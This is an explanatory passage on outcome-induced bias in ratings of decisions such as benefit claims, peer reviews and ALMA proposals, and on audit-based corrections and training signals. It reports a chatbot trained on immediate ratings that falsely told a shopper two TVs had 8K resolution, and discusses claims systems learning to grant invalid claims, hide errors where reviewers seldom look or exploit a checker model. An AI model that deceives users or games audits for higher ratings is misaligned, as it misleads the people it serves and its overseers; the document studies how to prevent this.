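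Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment in which they trained a system on claimants' ratings of its decisions and measured its accuracy before and after. The Meta study is the closest substitute, because its ratings came from the people who had received the answers and its reward model gave lower scores to some appropriate refusals. But a chatbot user who is refused can immediately ask something else, while a claimant may have to wait months for an appeal.

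## Correcting ratings for the outcome

A benefits office knows which claimants it paid and which it refused, so it can use statistics to correct their ratings for the outcome after collecting them. It can also try to collect less biased ratings by changing when it asks, whom it asks or what it asks about.

### Comparing people who got the same result

Suppose the office has two branches, North and South, and three claimants rate each one:

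| Branch | Ratings from denied claimants | Ratings from granted claimants | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2.5, 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.17 |
| South | 2 | 4, 4 | 3.33 |

North's mean rating is half a point higher than South's both among people who won and among people who lost. South has the higher overall mean only because it granted two out of three claims, while North granted one out of three.

The simplest correction is *stratification*, which compares people with the same outcome and gives each outcome the same weight in both branches. If the two outcomes count equally, North scores (2.5 + 4.5) / 2 = 3.5 and South scores (2 + 4) / 2 = 3.0.

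*Regression adjustment* reaches the same answer by fitting a formula to all six ratings:

rating = 2 + 0.5 × (1 for North, 0 for South) + 2 × (1 if granted, 0 if denied)

Regression is more convenient when outcomes come in many sizes, such as partial refunds, because few people then share the same result. But this formula assumes that winning adds the same two points at both branches, and Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review suggests that it often doesn't. If one branch's procedure is fairer, the gap between the branches will usually be larger among people who lost than among people who won. The regression would give a single number between those two gaps, and that number would depend on how many people had lost. Reporting the two gaps separately is safer.

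Both methods have trouble when a group is empty. System B in the worked example grants every claim, so it has no denied claimants to compare with System A's. Wang and colleagues, who coined the term "outcome-induced bias", had the same problem with grading data from Indiana University. A was the only grade that appeared in all 31 statistics courses taught in one semester, so comparing all 31 within grades would have meant discarding the data on everyone who got a B or worse.

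### An estimator that knows only the direction of the bias

Stratification assumes that claimants with the same outcome are, on average, equally biased at both branches. Wang and colleagues designed an estimator that assumes less. Their model treats a rating as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and the estimator assumes only that the bias rises with the outcome. In teaching, this means that a student with a better grade has a bias at least as high as that of a student with a worse grade, whichever courses they took. The estimator does not assume how much higher the bias is.

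The estimator chooses a quality for each course and a bias for each rater that make this total as small as possible, while respecting the ordering:

sum of (rating − quality − bias)² + *λ* × sum of (bias)²

The first sum is the part of the ratings that quality and bias don't explain, which the model treats as noise. The second penalizes large biases, and *λ* (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. When *λ* is zero, the estimator attributes as much as it can to bias, and if several answers fit equally well, it takes the one with the smallest biases. As *λ* goes to infinity, the estimated biases shrink to zero and the estimated qualities become the ordinary means.

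A small change to the branch example shows how an ordering can be enough. The averages for each branch and each outcome are the same as before, but the individual ratings are more spread out:

| Branch | Ratings from denied claimants | Ratings from granted claimants |
|---|---|---|
| North | 1.5, 3.5 | 4.5 |
| South | 2 | 3, 5 |

One person whom North refused gave it a 3.5, and one person whom South paid gave it only a 3. The refused person's bias can't be higher than the paid person's. If there is no noise, North must therefore be at least half a point better. The estimator's answer depends on how much it allows for noise:

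| *λ* | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Infinity | 3.17 | 3.33 |

With the original ratings, the estimator doesn't help. Every granted claimant gave a higher rating than every denied one, so the ordering is consistent with North being anything from 2.5 points better to 1.5 points worse. All of these answers fit perfectly when *λ* is zero, and the one with the smallest biases is the pair of raw means, 3.17 for North and 3.33 for South, which keeps South ahead. Raising *λ* changes nothing, and neither would a thousand more ratings with the same values, because knowing that winners are biased upward isn't enough to determine the size of the bias.

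Wang and colleagues prove that if there is no noise and *λ* is zero, the estimator's results converge on the true qualities as the number of raters per course grows. For this, it is enough that each grade makes up at least some fixed share of the students in every course, or that there is a complete ranking of all the students. They also prove that in some such settings, once there are enough ratings, the raw means put two courses in the right order less than 1% of the time.

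The proofs also assume that the biases follow a bell curve and are assigned in order, with the lowest going to the people with the worst outcomes. This matters a great deal for claims because it leaves no jump in bias between groups. Given enough raters, the most generous person in one group and the least generous in the next have almost the same bias, which makes it possible to determine the difference in quality. But in the original branch example, if North's quality is 3.5 and South's is 3.0, every denied claimant has a bias of −1 and every granted one a bias of +1, with nobody in between. Students with a B+ and an A− may well react almost alike, but that is less likely for two claimants when the office will pay only one's rent.

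### Choosing how much to blame on bias

Nobody knows how much of the variation in ratings is bias and how much is noise, so Wang and colleagues choose *λ* by cross-validation. The usual method is to fit a model to part of the data and check how well it predicts the rest. That doesn't work directly here, because each rater has their own bias and the model can't estimate the biases of raters who aren't in the data used to fit it.

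To get around this, their algorithm first lines up all the raters in an order that agrees with their outcomes. Within each course, it pairs raters who are next to each other in the line and hides one rating from each pair. After fitting the visible ratings with a given *λ*, it assigns each hidden rating the estimated bias of the nearest visible one. Many orders can agree with the same outcomes, so it averages over a large number of them. It then keeps the *λ* that best predicts the hidden ratings. Wang and colleagues prove that this leads to the right answer when the ratings contain only bias or only noise. They have no such proof for a mixture of the two, which is what real ratings contain.

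They tested the method on simulated ratings. In the test most like a set of grants and denials, half of the courses had 90% of their students in the lower outcome group and the other half had 10%. The estimator beat the ordinary mean and median whenever there was bias. When there was only noise, it did worse than the mean because it corrected for bias that wasn't there. When there was both bias and noise, the estimator with *λ* chosen by cross-validation did worse than a simple form of stratification, although the best possible *λ* would have beaten either one.

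A further test used real grades from ten sections of a business statistics course at Indiana University, with about 50 students each, but again simulated the ratings. Both the estimator and stratification did better with the full range of grades than with only pass or fail. Because the ratings were simulated, there is no evidence yet of how well the method works on ratings from real people. Wang and colleagues suggest using it alongside the ordinary mean and investigating further when the two give different results. They also warn that the analyst must check separately that the assumed ordering is right.

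Stratification therefore looks simpler and better for an office with two outcomes, grant and refuse. The estimator is more useful where outcomes have many levels, as with course grades, review scores or partial payments.

### When the outcome is what needs judging

All of these methods assume that the outcome is separate from the quality being measured. That is reasonable for a course, since the grade isn't part of the teaching. But when someone rates the decision on their claim, the outcome is the decision itself, so adjusting for it also removes the harm of a wrongful refusal from the ratings. Adjusting hospital ratings for whether patients received pain relief would likewise hide the harm to those refused relief they needed.

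Adding a third, very strict system to the worked example shows how much this matters. System C grants 200 of the 600 valid claims and refuses everyone else, so it wrongly refuses 400 people. Claimants rate it by the same rule as before.

| System | Correct decisions out of 1,000 | Mean from granted claimants | Mean from denied claimants | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (careful) | 900 | 4.47 | 2.43 | 3.61 |
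| B (grants everything) | 600 | 4.30 | – | 4.30 |
| C (very strict) | 600 | 4.50 | 2.25 | 2.70 |

C's raw rating is 0.91 points below A's. After stratification with equal weights, A scores 3.45 and C scores 3.38. C wrongly refuses 340 more people than A does, and the adjustment removes nearly all of the effect of those refusals on the ratings. The remaining 0.07-point gap exists only because these claimants give some weight to whether the decision was correct, not just to whether they won.

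Adjusted means can hide the fact that a system is too strict, but going back to the raw means doesn't solve the problem, because they favor generous systems. The raw means put System B first, 1.6 points above System C, even though B and C make the same number of errors. The gap exists because B's errors please people and C's don't.

The office can't work out from the ratings alone how many of its denials were wrong. Under the worked example's rule, the average rating from denied claimants is a starting level plus 0.5 times the share of denials that were correct. System A's average of 2.43 fits a starting level of 2.0 with 86% of denials correct, but it fits a starting level of 2.2 with 46% correct equally well. The ratings therefore can't show whether granting 58% of claims is too strict, too generous or about right. To find out, someone has to decide a sample of the cases again.

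Adjusted ratings can even favor the worse system. Suppose that people with valid claims expect to win and give a 4 when they do, while people with invalid claims are pleasantly surprised to win and give a 5. Among people whose claims were granted, System A then averages 4.07 and System B averages 4.40. Comparing people with the same result favors B because a larger share of the claims it granted were invalid.

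Adjusting for the outcome makes sense when the person or thing being rated had no part in deciding it. If software decides claims and clerks explain the decisions by phone, a clerk who handles more refusals should not get a worse score for that. The same applies when ratings are used to compare two versions of a letter or the waiting times at two branches. Peer review is harder to classify because the recommendation is part of the review. Adjusting for the recommendation protects strict reviewers from angry authors, but it also protects reviewers who reject good papers.

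### Asking before people know the result

An office could avoid some of these difficulties by collecting ratings before it announces a decision. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, propose something similar for scientific conferences, partly in response to the bias that Goldberg and colleagues found in authors' ratings. The conference would release each review in two stages:

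1. Authors see the reviewer's summary of the paper, its strengths and any clarifying questions.
2. Authors rate how well the reviewer understood the paper and whether the questions show careful reading.
3. The conference locks those ratings and releases the weaknesses and the score.

The senior reviewers who recommend a final decision would see the authors' ratings, along with each reviewer's average across other papers. Reviewers with high averages could earn a public badge, while those with repeated low averages could face limits on future reviewing and even on submitting their own papers.

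Locking the ratings prevents authors from punishing a reviewer for a score they have already seen. But authors may be able to guess the verdict from a short or lukewarm list of strengths. They also never rate the criticisms, which may be the most valuable part of a review and the most likely to contain a serious mistake. Averaging over several papers reduces the effect of one vindictive author, as Kim and colleagues intend, but it offers less protection to a strict reviewer whose faint praise disappoints every author.

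Kim and colleagues recognize that reviewers could pad the list of strengths, and suggest limiting its length. If a paper is weak and has few strengths to list, they suggest the conference could exempt the reviewer from being rated. The idea's effect on the bias is still unknown, and they recommend trying it first in workshops or small tracks. Holding back reviews is at least practical at a large conference, since NeurIPS did it in 2025 for a different purpose. According to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle*, reviewers who had submitted papers had to hand in their reviews before they could see the reviews of their own papers.

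*Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (2026) describes a new journal design in which authors rate the helpfulness of every report after the journal has decided on their paper. A top rating of 5 adds 3 points to the reviewer's reputation, and a rating of 1 or 2 subtracts 5, so a reviewer needs five top ratings to make up for three bad ones. If authors behave as they did at NeurIPS, reviewers who recommend rejection will bear most of the risk of losing reputation.

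Airbnb, the home rental site, also changed when people see information, but did so to prevent retaliation. Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews* explains that the site used to publish each review immediately, so a host could read a guest's complaint and respond with a bad review of the guest. In an experiment, Airbnb hid reviews until both sides had submitted theirs or two weeks had passed since checkout. A later paper by one of the researchers, *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, reports that the change made reviews less reciprocal but had no detectable effect on market outcomes, even in large samples. Less biased ratings may therefore not lead to better decisions. Airbnb's method also wouldn't remove outcome-induced bias, because guests already know how their stay went when they write their reviews. To remove that bias, a claims office would have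 to hide its decision until people had submitted their ratings.

Early ratings suit decisions with a visible stage before the result, such as a job interview, a disability assessment or a tribunal hearing. The office can ask whether the assessor listened and had the right documents before people know the result, so the result can't affect their answers. A refund system that decides in two seconds has no earlier stage to rate. Early ratings also measure only the process, since people can't rate a decision they haven't seen.

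### Asking people with nothing to gain

ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, dealt with the bias by changing who gives the ratings. Astronomers compete for time on its telescopes, submitting roughly 1,600 proposals a year. Since 2021, most proposing teams have had to name a member to rank ten other proposals and write comments on each. Applicants receive the ranks and the comments.

For three years, ALMA asked lead applicants to rate the comments. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, report that applicants found 22% of them very helpful, 49% somewhat helpful, 27% inaccurate or unhelpful and 2% unprofessional. But comments that came with a good rank got better ratings. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022) had found the same in the first year. Carpenter and Corvillón think one likely reason is that applicants saw the rank beside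 the comment when they rated it.

In 2025 the observatory asked reviewers instead. Each rated other reviewers' comments on proposals they had also reviewed, without seeing the ranks or who had written the comments. The 228 volunteers completed 3,420 evaluations and rated 54% of the comments as high quality, 36% as adequate and 10% as low quality.

Neutral readers rated 90% of the comments at least adequate, while applicants found only 71% helpful. Carpenter and Corvillón warn against comparing these figures because the two surveys used different categories, so the gap doesn't show how much bias the switch to neutral readers removed.

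The new raters have a great advantage because they know the proposals but didn't write them. They may still be biased, since they had just ranked the same proposals and could prefer comments that agree with their own rankings. Hiding the rank also doesn't fully hide the verdict, because a comment that lists four serious flaws makes it fairly obvious. ALMA could test for this by checking whether comments that came with poor ranks still get lower scores.

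The survey also measured the quality of the comments, not whether the ranks were right, and it may not be possible for a survey to do more. When two ALMA reviewers had ranked the same two proposals, they agreed on which was better only 56–57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to ALMA, more than a quarter of proposals got the best possible rank from one reviewer and the worst possible from another. People can still judge whether a comment is clear and specific when reviewers agree this little about the right rank.

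This approach suits written reasons, such as feedback on a grant application or an explanation of why a platform removed a post. A benefits office could ask staff at one branch to rate another branch's letters. The office would have to compare refusals only with other refusals, because raters can tell the result from the letter. They could judge whether a letter explains the decision well, but they would need the full file to judge whether the decision was right.

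### Asking about faults that someone can check

A third option is to keep the affected people as raters but ask them to identify specific faults. Since October 2024, ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for conferences on language technology, has let authors report problems with their reviews from a list, such as rudeness or an unsupported claim that a paper is "not novel". A conference organizer can check the report against the review.

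The outcome still affects who reports a problem. A similar list was used at the 2023 meeting of ACL, the main conference in the field, where authors complained most about reviews with low scores and many reasons to reject. Such reviews may be worse, or rejected authors may search harder for faults. Checking each report removes false ones but doesn't find faults that satisfied people didn't mention.

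For example, suppose an office's letters misstate the claimant's income in 10% of cases, whatever the decision. Denied claimants report 80% of these mistakes and granted claimants report 20%. System A, which denies 42% of claims, would get about 4.5 reports per 100 letters, and System B, which denies none, would get 2. System A would appear to make more than twice as many mistakes as System B, even though their letters are equally accurate and every report is true.

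Adjusting for the outcome is right here, because a misstated income is a mistake whether the claim was granted or denied. Among granted claimants, both systems get 2 reports per 100 letters. The office could also ask every claimant to confirm the stated income instead of waiting for complaints, which would reduce the difference in how often granted and denied claimants report mistakes.

Questions like these suit decisions that depend on facts the affected person knows, such as income, dates of employment or whether a parcel arrived. They are less useful for disputes about judgment. An organizer can check a research grant applicant's claim that a reviewer misread the budget, but can't look up whether the reviewer underestimated the idea.

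### Asking after the consequences are known

The last option is to wait until people know the outcome before asking for their ratings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper who rates the advice immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Training on such ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for raising expectations, whether or not the product meets them.

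In one example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three on offer had it, but a chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two did. To measure the harm, the researchers gave each shopper a utility score. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an item that didn't meet their requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and average utility fell below zero, so the average shopper would have been better off buying nothing.

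Their alternative is to show raters what happened before asking for a rating. Letting real customers make bad purchases would be slow and somewhat unethical, so a second language model simulates the result. The simulation can be inaccurate, but it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. In the training runs, a language model also played the customer and gave the ratings.

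Liang and colleagues then tried both chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
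| Regret rate (buyers returning the item) | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that surveyed customers at the end of the chat would have seen no difference between a chatbot that misled them and one that didn't.

Delayed ratings work well for product recommendations because the customer's experience is the right standard. A recommendation is good if it leaves the customer with a suitable product. The same is roughly true of career advice, restaurant suggestions and tutor matching. Delayed ratings would also expose a claims system that falsely promised payment.

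Waiting to collect ratings does introduce the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found, since people will judge good advice harshly if it turns out badly through bad luck. This matters less when comparing two systems than when judging a single decision, because good and bad luck should roughly cancel out over thousands of customers.

A bigger problem is that some people learn nothing by waiting. In the human study, people who hadn't bought anything received no further information before their second rating. If a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase, they would not have found out. Refused applicants are in the same position. For example, only people who get a loan eventually find out whether they can repay it.

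Even people whose benefit claims are approved may learn nothing about whether the decision was correct. Someone who gets housing benefit by mistake will probably be just as pleased a year later, unless the office discovers the error and asks for the money back.

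## Combining ratings with ground-truth audits

In a ground-truth audit, reviewers decide cases again. This costs far more per case than a survey, so an office can audit only a small share of its decisions, though it may have ratings for many of them. The office can then use the audits as the standard of correctness and the ratings to learn more from each audit or choose which cases to audit.

### How to run an audit

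A sound audit goes like this:

1. List every decision from the period, including those that nobody rated, and separate the grants from the denials.
2. Draw a random sample from each list. If a sampled case is hard to review, don't swap it for an easier one.
3. Remove the first decision and the rating from each file and give it to a qualified reviewer, who decides the case afresh and asks for any missing facts.
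4. Give some of the same cases to a second reviewer, who doesn't know what the first one decided, and record how often the two disagree.
5. Compare the reviewers' decisions with the system's, and calculate one error rate for grants and another for denials.

Reviewers should not see the first decision or the rating. They may look for reasons to agree with the decision, and an angry comment could influence them.

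Suppose System A from the worked example decides 100,000 claims a year, and the office audits 400 grants and 400 denials. The office should find about 28 wrongful grants (6.9%) and 57 wrongful denials (14.3%), with 95% margins of error of about 2.5 percentage points for grants and 3.4 for denials. Since 58% of the decisions are grants, the overall error rate is 0.58 × 6.9% + 0.42 × 14.3% = 10%, give or take 2 points. If the office decided a million claims instead, 800 audits would give the same precision.

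Auditors who checked 400 of System B's grants would find about 160 mistakes. This would rule out System B as the more accurate system, however high its ratings were.

### Two American programs that audit grants and denials

The United States has audited two large benefit programs in roughly this way for decades. For unemployment insurance, states draw random samples of paid and denied claims every week. Independent investigators then verify each claimant's wages, reason for being out of work, job search and availability for work, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. The department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) sets out the current rules. States also audit the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes buy food. A federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling*, sets the sample sizes and forbids substituting one household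 for another.

| | Unemployment insurance | SNAP |
|---|---|---|
| Paid cases audited per state each year | 480 (360 in the ten smallest states) | From 300 in small states to 1,020 or 2,400 in large ones |
| Denials audited per state each year | 150 of each of three types | From 150 to 680 or 800, including terminated and suspended benefits |
| Errors in payments | 12.65% overpaid, 0.50% underpaid (year to June 2025) | 10.62%, over- and underpaid together (fiscal 2025) |
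| Errors in denials | 11.26% of denials based on low past earnings were improper (2023) | 43.81%, including procedural errors (fiscal 2024) |

The larger SNAP samples are standard, but a state may use the smaller ones if it agrees not to dispute its error rate on the basis of sample size.

The payment figures are shares of the money paid. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* puts unemployment overpayments at $4.55 billion. The U.S. Department of Agriculture, which runs SNAP, puts that program's errors at $10.1 billion (USDA, 2026).

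These headline rates count an "underpayment" when someone received too little, but they leave out people who should have received a benefit and got nothing. System C, the very strict system from the previous section, wrongly refuses 400 people but never pays anyone by mistake, so its payment error rate could be zero. Ratings reward an office for granting too much, but a payment error rate can have the opposite effect.

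That matters more now that the SNAP error rate affects state budgets. States with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost of their residents' benefits, in most cases as soon as October 2027. A state could lower its rate by calculating benefits more carefully, but also by refusing doubtful applications.

Audits of denials are the obvious safeguard, though they get less attention. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that between 9% and 19% of unemployment denials were improper over the previous ten years. The annual audit doesn't estimate how much money those people lost, but a 1998 pilot study put it at over 3% of all regular benefits that states paid.

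The audit also separates wrongful denials that the agency or an appeal had already corrected from those still uncorrected when the audit finished. This supplements appeal records, which can't show how many wrongful denials went unchallenged.

These figures depend on what counts as an error. In California, 97.45% of the denials based on low earnings contained an error, but only 25.58% were improper. Nearly three-quarters of the errors were failures to follow the procedure for checking a claimant's more recent wages, in cases where the denial was still correct.

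SNAP's figure for denials has the same problem. In fiscal 2024 it ranged from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* explains that reviewers record an error if the notice to the household was unclear, even when the denial was correct. An unclear notice is a real failing that claimants can judge for themselves, but it isn't a wrongful denial, so an office should report the two separately.

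### Using ratings to extend an audit

An office with 500 audits and 10,000 ratings would like to use both. It could build a formula that predicts from a claimant's rating, and from whether the claimant won, how likely the decision is to be correct. On their own, these predictions could be badly wrong. *Prediction-powered inference*, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) describe in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses the audited cases to measure how wrong they are and corrects for it:

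estimated share correct = average prediction in the unaudited cases + average of (audit result − prediction) in the audited cases

The audit result is 1 if the reviewer agrees with the decision and 0 if not. Suppose the predictions average 94% in the 10,000 unaudited cases and 93% in the 500 audited ones, where the reviewers find that 89% of decisions were correct. The predictions are 4 points too high in the audited cases, so the estimate for the rest is 94% − 4% = 90%. The audits alone would have given 89%. The two estimates differ because the audited cases had slightly worse ratings than the others, which suggests that the sample contained slightly more errors by chance.

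Outcome-induced bias does no harm here. If delight at winning raises every prediction by 10 points, it does so in both groups of cases, and the correction subtracts those 10 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the same kind of estimator to evaluate the output of AI models, with automatic scores as the cheap signal and human judgment as the expensive one.

The 95% confidence interval is

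estimate ± 1.96 × √(*V*₁ / *n* + *V*₂ / *N*)

where *n* is the number of audited cases and *N* the number of unaudited ones. *V*₁ is the variance of the prediction errors, and *V*₂ is the variance of the predictions themselves. With many ratings, the second term nearly vanishes and the precision depends on how large the prediction errors are.

The method does not require accurate predictions, but the audited cases must be a random sample of the same decisions. If the office audited only people who answered the survey, the result would not apply to people who didn't. The office can include everyone by treating "no rating" as another possible answer. It also has to build the prediction formula from other data, such as last year's audits. If it has none, it can use cross-prediction, a variant from *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), to build the formula from the audited cases themselves.

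Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that survey statisticians have long used the same formula for averages, under the name "difference estimator".

### How much the ratings add

The gain depends on *r*, the correlation between the predictions and the audit results. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that when ratings are plentiful and the office gives the predictions the best possible weight, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − *r*² times what it would be with audits alone. The audits therefore gain in effective size by a factor of

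1 / (1 − *r*²)

Combining 500 audits with predictions based on the ratings gives an estimate about as precise as 550 audits alone if the predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the audit results, and 980 if the correlation is 0.7. In large samples, no other unbiased method gives a more precise estimate from the same predictions.

For claims, the correlation is probably nearer the bottom of that range. In the worked example, correctness affects people's ratings, but winning affects them four times as much. If individual ratings vary around their averages with a standard deviation of one point, the correlation between rating and correctness under System A is only about 0.19. Adjusting for who won raises it to about 0.2. Combined with the ratings, the 500 audits would then give about as precise an estimate as 520 audits alone.

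So ratings can save an office some auditing, but perhaps only 20 cases' worth. Other easily collected information may save more. Claimants' answers to "Did the letter state your income correctly?" should predict errors more closely than a score out of five. A second AI model that reads the whole file might too, though it could make the same mistakes as the first. The correction works for any of these signals, alone or combined.

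With very few audits, adding ratings can even make the estimate worse. The original version of the method gives the predictions full weight, which is a bad idea if they are poor. *PPI++* (2023) improves on it by estimating from the audited cases how much weight the predictions deserve, and says that its results "always improve" on those from audits alone. But Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only in large samples, because a small audit can't estimate the right weight reliably. For data that follow a bell curve, the predictions help only if

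*r* > 1 / √(*n* − 2)

By this rule, a correlation of 0.19 is worth using only with more than about 30 audits. The threshold rises to about 60 if the office uses half of its audits to choose the weight and the other half to make the estimate. Mani and colleagues recommend this split because using the same cases for both tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. These numbers are only rough guides, since correctness is yes-or-no and doesn't follow a bell curve, but an office with several hundred audits can use the ratings with little risk.

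### Choosing which cases to audit

Ratings may be more useful for choosing which cases to audit. If errors are more common among denials with low ratings, reviewers who audit more of those denials will find more errors to correct. The office then has to adjust its estimate of the overall error rate, because it audited some kinds of cases more often than others.

Suppose System A decides 10,000 claims and gets 1,000 of them wrong. The office audits one in five of the low-rated denials and one in 20 of everything else:

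| Group | Decisions | Audits | Errors found | Each one stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rated denials | 1,500 | 300 | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Other denials | 2,700 | 135 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Grants | 5,800 | 290 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **725** | **110** | | **1,000** |

Reviewers find errors in 15% of the audited cases, which overstates the true rate of 10%. To correct this, the office uses *inverse probability weighting*, dividing each error by the chance that it would audit that case. An error from the group with a one-in-five chance counts as 5, and one from a group with a one-in-20 chance counts as 20. If the office had spread the 725 audits evenly over all the claims, it would have found about 73 errors instead of 110 and estimated the overall rate about as precisely.

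The best audit plan for finding errors differs slightly from the best plan for measuring them. In this example, auditing low-rated denials at about 1.7 times the rate for other denials, rather than four times, would give the most precise estimate. An office that wants to help as many wrongly refused people as possible might still prefer to concentrate its audits on low-rated denials.

The office should not do so by auditing fewer grants, because neither complaints nor low ratings are likely to reveal the wrongful ones. If it stopped auditing grants, it would find none of the 400 errors among them, and weighting cannot correct for a group that has no chance of being audited. The SNAP regulation guards against this by requiring that every household subject to review have "an equal or known chance" of selection.

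Targeting and prediction also work together:

estimated share correct = average prediction in all cases + (1 / number of cases) × sum over audited cases of (audit result − prediction) / (chance of an audit)

Mani and colleagues note that prediction-powered inference is a special case of this type of estimator, which causal inference researchers have used for years. The ratings then help choose which cases to audit and also serve as inputs to the predictions.

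### Putting audits into training

Audits can also change what a system learns. When the worked example's system grants an invalid claim, it earns a rating of 4.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get for a correct denial. If the office trains it on ratings, it needs a penalty that outweighs this gain of 1.5 points. But the office can apply the penalty only when an audit uncovers the mistake. If it audits 5% of cases, the penalty must be more than

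1.5 / 0.05 = 30 points

on a scale where the best rating is 5.

Even that is enough only if the system can identify the claim as invalid with certainty. Usually it can't, and granting a valid claim earns 2.5 points more than denying it. With a penalty of 31 points, the system would score highest by granting any claim with more than about a 2% chance of being valid. For it to grant only claims that are more likely valid than not, the expected penalty for a wrongful grant has to be 4 points, so that the system loses as much by granting an invalid claim as it gains by granting a valid one.

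| Share of cases audited | Penalty that removes the gain from a wrongful grant | Penalty that makes the system grant only claims that are probably valid |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150 | 400 |
| 5% | 30 | 80 |
| 20% | 7.5 | 20 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 4 |

If the office audits some kinds of case more than others, it has to divide each audit result by the audit rate for that kind of case. Otherwise the system will learn to make its mistakes where reviewers seldom look. The system also must not be able to detect beforehand which cases reviewers will check, so the office should choose them after the system has made its decisions.

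Rare, very large penalties make training erratic. At an audit rate of 5%, 19 out of 20 wrongful grants still receive their full rating, and the other one receives an 80-point penalty. Even over 1,000 wrongful grants, the average penalty could easily be anywhere from 3 to 5 points, rather than the expected 4. Developers sometimes cap extreme rewards to keep training stable, but a cap of 10 points would reduce the expected penalty to half a point, and the system would go back to granting invalid claims.

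The office could instead train a second model to predict reviewers' decisions, and apply a small penalty to every grant that looks wrong according to that model. That would be steadier, but the system might learn to exploit the second model's mistakes.

A few audited cases need extra weight to outweigh the ratings, just as the audit penalty does. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) considers a similar problem, in which a developer has many biased judgments from an AI model and a few reliable ones from people. It says that mixing the two does not generally correct the bias and may reinforce it. In the worked example, suppose 95% of the training signals come from ratings, which score a wrongful grant 1.5 points above a correct denial, and 5% come from reviewers, who score the wrongful grant 1 point below the correct denial. The average signal still favors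 the wrongful grant by 1.375 points.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the amount of trusted data needed. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies how much training relies on each human answer, without labels marking the biased ones. On one test set with three biased answers for every unbiased one, its reward model was right 67.6% of the time, compared with about 1.7% for versions that relied on every answer equally. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how much each piece of feedback affected a reward model, which helps to locate biased raters. An office could use a similar method to choose which ratings to check. But neither method can show whether a particular claim was valid, and the people who like a wrongful grant may all agree in their ratings.

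### Rewarding only audited correctness

A simpler plan is to leave ratings out of the reward. The system earns 1 point for each audited decision that was correct and nothing for one that was wrong. Its best strategy is then to grant a claim whenever it is more likely valid than not, and the office doesn't have to know how much people like winning. If refusing a valid claim does more harm than paying an invalid one, the office can penalize wrongful denials more heavily, and anyone can see and dispute that choice.

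The office would use the ratings to check how claimants are treated. Before adopting a new version of the system, it would compare answers about letters, delays and appeals among claimants who got the same outcome. It would reject a version that treated people noticeably worse, even if that version made fewer errors. Ratings above that standard would not count in a version's favor.

Training only on audited cases gives the system far fewer examples to learn from. An office with 100,000 claims and a 5% audit rate would have 5,000 training signals instead of up to 100,000. For claims, this still seems better than using the ratings, which mostly reflect whether the claimant won and contain little information about whether the decision was correct. The tradeoff may be different for a chatbot that chats or tutors, where the user's experience is a large part of what makes an answer good.

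### When the audit is wrong

Reviewers make mistakes, and these don't cancel out. Suppose they misjudge 5% of cases at random. When they check System A's grants, they will miss a few of the wrongful ones but wrongly object to many more of the correct ones, simply because there are more of those. They will report an error rate of 11.2% instead of 6.9%. If reviewers err in a share *e* of cases, the correction is

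true error rate = (reported rate − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

The office can estimate *e* from how often two reviewers disagree. Two reviewers who independently make mistakes in 5% of cases will disagree about 9.5% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they will disagree less often and look more reliable than they are.

The correction makes sense only if there is a right answer. Income and dates of employment usually have one. ALMA's reviewers agreed on which of two scientific proposals was better only slightly more often than if they had guessed, so an audit of proposal decisions would mostly add more opinions.

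The American programs deal with this partly by checking their own auditors. States review about 50,000 SNAP cases a year, and USDA reviews about half of those again, according to FOX 5 NY's *USDA*. For unemployment insurance, states met in Fort Worth in August 2026 to review one another's audits of paid claims, under the U.S. Department of Labor's *Training and Employment Notice No. 12-25*. These checks matter more when a bad result costs the state money, because the state employs the first reviewers. The federal government doubted state reviews even before the new SNAP charges. *Provisions To Improve the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program's Quality Control System* (2023), a proposal from FNS, the USDA agency in charge of SNAP, cites earlier reviews of the integrity of the states' work.

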